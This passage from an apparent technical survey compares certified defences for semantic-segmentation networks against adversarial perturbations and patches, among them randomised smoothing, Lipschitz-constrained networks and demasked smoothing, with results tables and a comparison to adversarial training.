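| Smoothed, full size, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
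| Smoothed, full size, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
| Smoothed, half size, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
| Smoothed, quarter size, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

Pascal Context, a set of more varied photographs with 59 classes, was much harder. At a radius of 0.17, the full-size smoothed network had 55% accuracy and left 22% of pixels unlabelled. At 0.82, the quarter-size version had 10% accuracy and left 61% unlabelled.

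The 88% accuracy is proven only for changes within an ℓ2 radius of 0.17, which is tiny for images of this size. Changing every colour value of a full Cityscapes image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 79, more than 450 times that radius. An attacker who stays within the radius and changes values by a single digital step can alter fewer than 1,900 of the image's 6.3 million values. Even the largest radius in the table does not cover a 2 × 2 patch that changes each of its 12 colour values by a quarter of the full range. Within its radius, the certificate holds against every attack algorithm, including unknown ones, but it covers almost none of the attacks in the earlier tests.

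### Faster certificates

Randomised smoothing is too slow for a moving car, and one later version takes about 20 minutes per image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling altogether. They constrain every layer of a DeepLabv3-like network so that the whole network has a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that an input change of size ε can change the output by at most L · ε. If a correctly labelled pixel's top logit leads the next one by a margin m, flipping it takes a change of at least

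r = m / (√2 · L)

The attacker must also divide a limited total change in the output among the pixels. An attack can flip a set of pixels only if their r² values sum to at most ε². The program sorts the pixels from smallest r to largest and counts how many it can include before the sum exceeds ε². If every pixel had r = 0.001, an attack with ε = 0.1 could flip at most 0.1² / 0.001² = 10,000 pixels, about 1% of a 1024 × 1024 image.

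On Cityscapes images of that size, the method guarantees an average accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1, compared with 83.1% for SegCertify. At ε = 0.17, it guarantees 77.3%, compared with 84.8% for SegCertify. The method takes one pass and about 0.1 seconds, while SegCertify takes about a minute. Its guarantee is also free of sampling error. However, the perturbation limits are equally tiny, and the design excludes standard attention layers because they have no Lipschitz constant.

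A guarantee for a whole street scene can also be much stronger than one for a small object. Massena and colleagues trained a network to find polyps in endoscopy images. At ε = 0.1, they could guarantee only that it would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels, including those it already misses without an attack. At ε = 0.3, the bound was 87%.

Other successors change what the certificate guarantees. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives unstable pixels a coarser label, such as vehicle instead of car, so fewer remain unlabelled. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) replaces smoothing with another statistical method for deriving probabilistic guarantees.

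### Certificates against patches

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced demasked smoothing, a defence against patches of any colour up to a chosen size. It hides different parts of the image in turn, fills the gaps with an inpainting model, and segments each reconstructed image. The segmentation network needs no special training.

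Recovery mode is meant to keep the right label despite the patch. The program divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies, each showing every fifth column. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies of the clean image yield the same label for a pixel, at least three still yield that label after any attack, so the majority vote cannot change.

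Detection mode has the easier aim of raising an alert. It uses wider, overlapping columns so that at least one mask hides the patch completely, wherever it is. The program compares the normal segmentation with the segmentations of all the masked copies and raises an alert at any pixel where they disagree. The copy that hides the patch is identical to its clean version, so its labels don't change under attack. If all the segmentations agreed on a pixel in the clean image, an attack that changes that pixel's label in the normal segmentation will therefore cause a disagreement.

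The next table gives results for patches covering 1% of the image in detection mode and 0.5% in recovery mode. "Certified" is the share of pixels that are both correct and certified.

| Mode, network and dataset | Normal mIoU | mIoU with defence | Certified (%) | False alerts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, BEiT-B, ADE20K | 53.1 | 53.1 | 63.6 | 20.0 |
| Recovery, BEiT-B, ADE20K | 53.1 | 24.9 | 46.2 | – |
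| Detection, PSPNet, COCO-Stuff | 37.8 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 21.4 |
| Recovery, PSPNet, COCO-Stuff | 37.8 | 21.9 | 29.5 | – |

Recovery halves BEiT-B's mIoU, which is unsurprising when each copy shows only a fifth of the image. Every pixel still gets a label, but on ADE20K more than half have no certificate or the wrong label. Rare classes do worst. On average, BEiT-B is guaranteed to label correctly only 13% of each class's pixels, against 41% for large classes such as road and sky. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged but raises a false alert on a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels.

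Both modes assume a single patch and an upper bound on its size. The 0.5% bound would not cover OmniPatch, which fills 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. A defender can choose a larger bound. Yatsura and colleagues found that detection still worked well for patches of 5%, while recovery gradually worsened as patch size increased to 2%. No certified method can recover an object that the patch covers completely.

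Recent work on patch certificates mostly concerns labels for the whole image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certifies classifiers that can assign several labels to one image, and *MRCert* (2026) recovers a single label by comparing predictions under different masks. Both build on an earlier masking defence, PatchCleanser. Yatsura and colleagues considered it unclear how to extend PatchCleanser to segmentation, where masked pixels need labels too. Demasked smoothing still appears to be the main patch certificate for segmentation.

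### Comparison with adversarial training

The running costs below come from different hardware and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Running cost per image | Effect on clean images | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbation set and limit | One normal pass | Small loss on PASCAL VOC, larger on ADE20K | Strong white-box tests, no proof |
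| Entropy detector | It disturbs the output statistics, and the attacker lacks the detector | One normal pass and a simple classifier | Same labels, some false alarms | Untested |
| Diffusion purification | Perturbation size, through the amount of noise | From about 0.2 seconds | Can alter the content | Large drops for classifiers |
| Randomised smoothing | ℓ2 limit | One to several minutes | Lower accuracy, unlabelled pixels | Proof within a tiny radius |
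| Lipschitz network | ℓ2 limit | About 0.1 seconds | Less accurate than the best smoothed networks | Proof within a tiny radius |
| Demasked smoothing | One patch of limited size | About 11 to 18 GPU-seconds | Much lower mIoU, or false alerts | Proof for certified pixels |

Adversarial training requires the most knowledge of the attack during development, because the training program must construct the perturbations. It adds computation only during training, whereas smoothing and purification add computation for every image the network processes. That added computation rules out most of the alternatives for a car that has to process many images a second.

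Adversarial training also has the best evidence of protection against small changes across the whole image. The robust UPerNet of Croce and colleagues still labels about 72% of PASCAL VOC pixels correctly at 8/255 under several strong white-box attacks. The certificates cover much smaller changes, the entropy detector has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works, and purification lost much of its apparent advantage when researchers attacked it properly. For patches, demasked smoothing offers provable protection, while training on small changes offers limited and poorly tested protection.

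A defender can also combine these methods with adversarial training. An entropy detector can monitor an adversarially trained network with almost no extra computation, although the tests by Maag and colleagues don't show how well it would detect attacks on such a network. Nie and colleagues found that cleaning images first improved an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack, but they used the same attacks that had made purification alone look more robust than it was. Demasked smoothing works with any segmentation network, so it could add a patch certificate to a network trained against small changes. The network would still need to segment inpainted images well, and no proof would cover an attacker who used a patch and small changes together.
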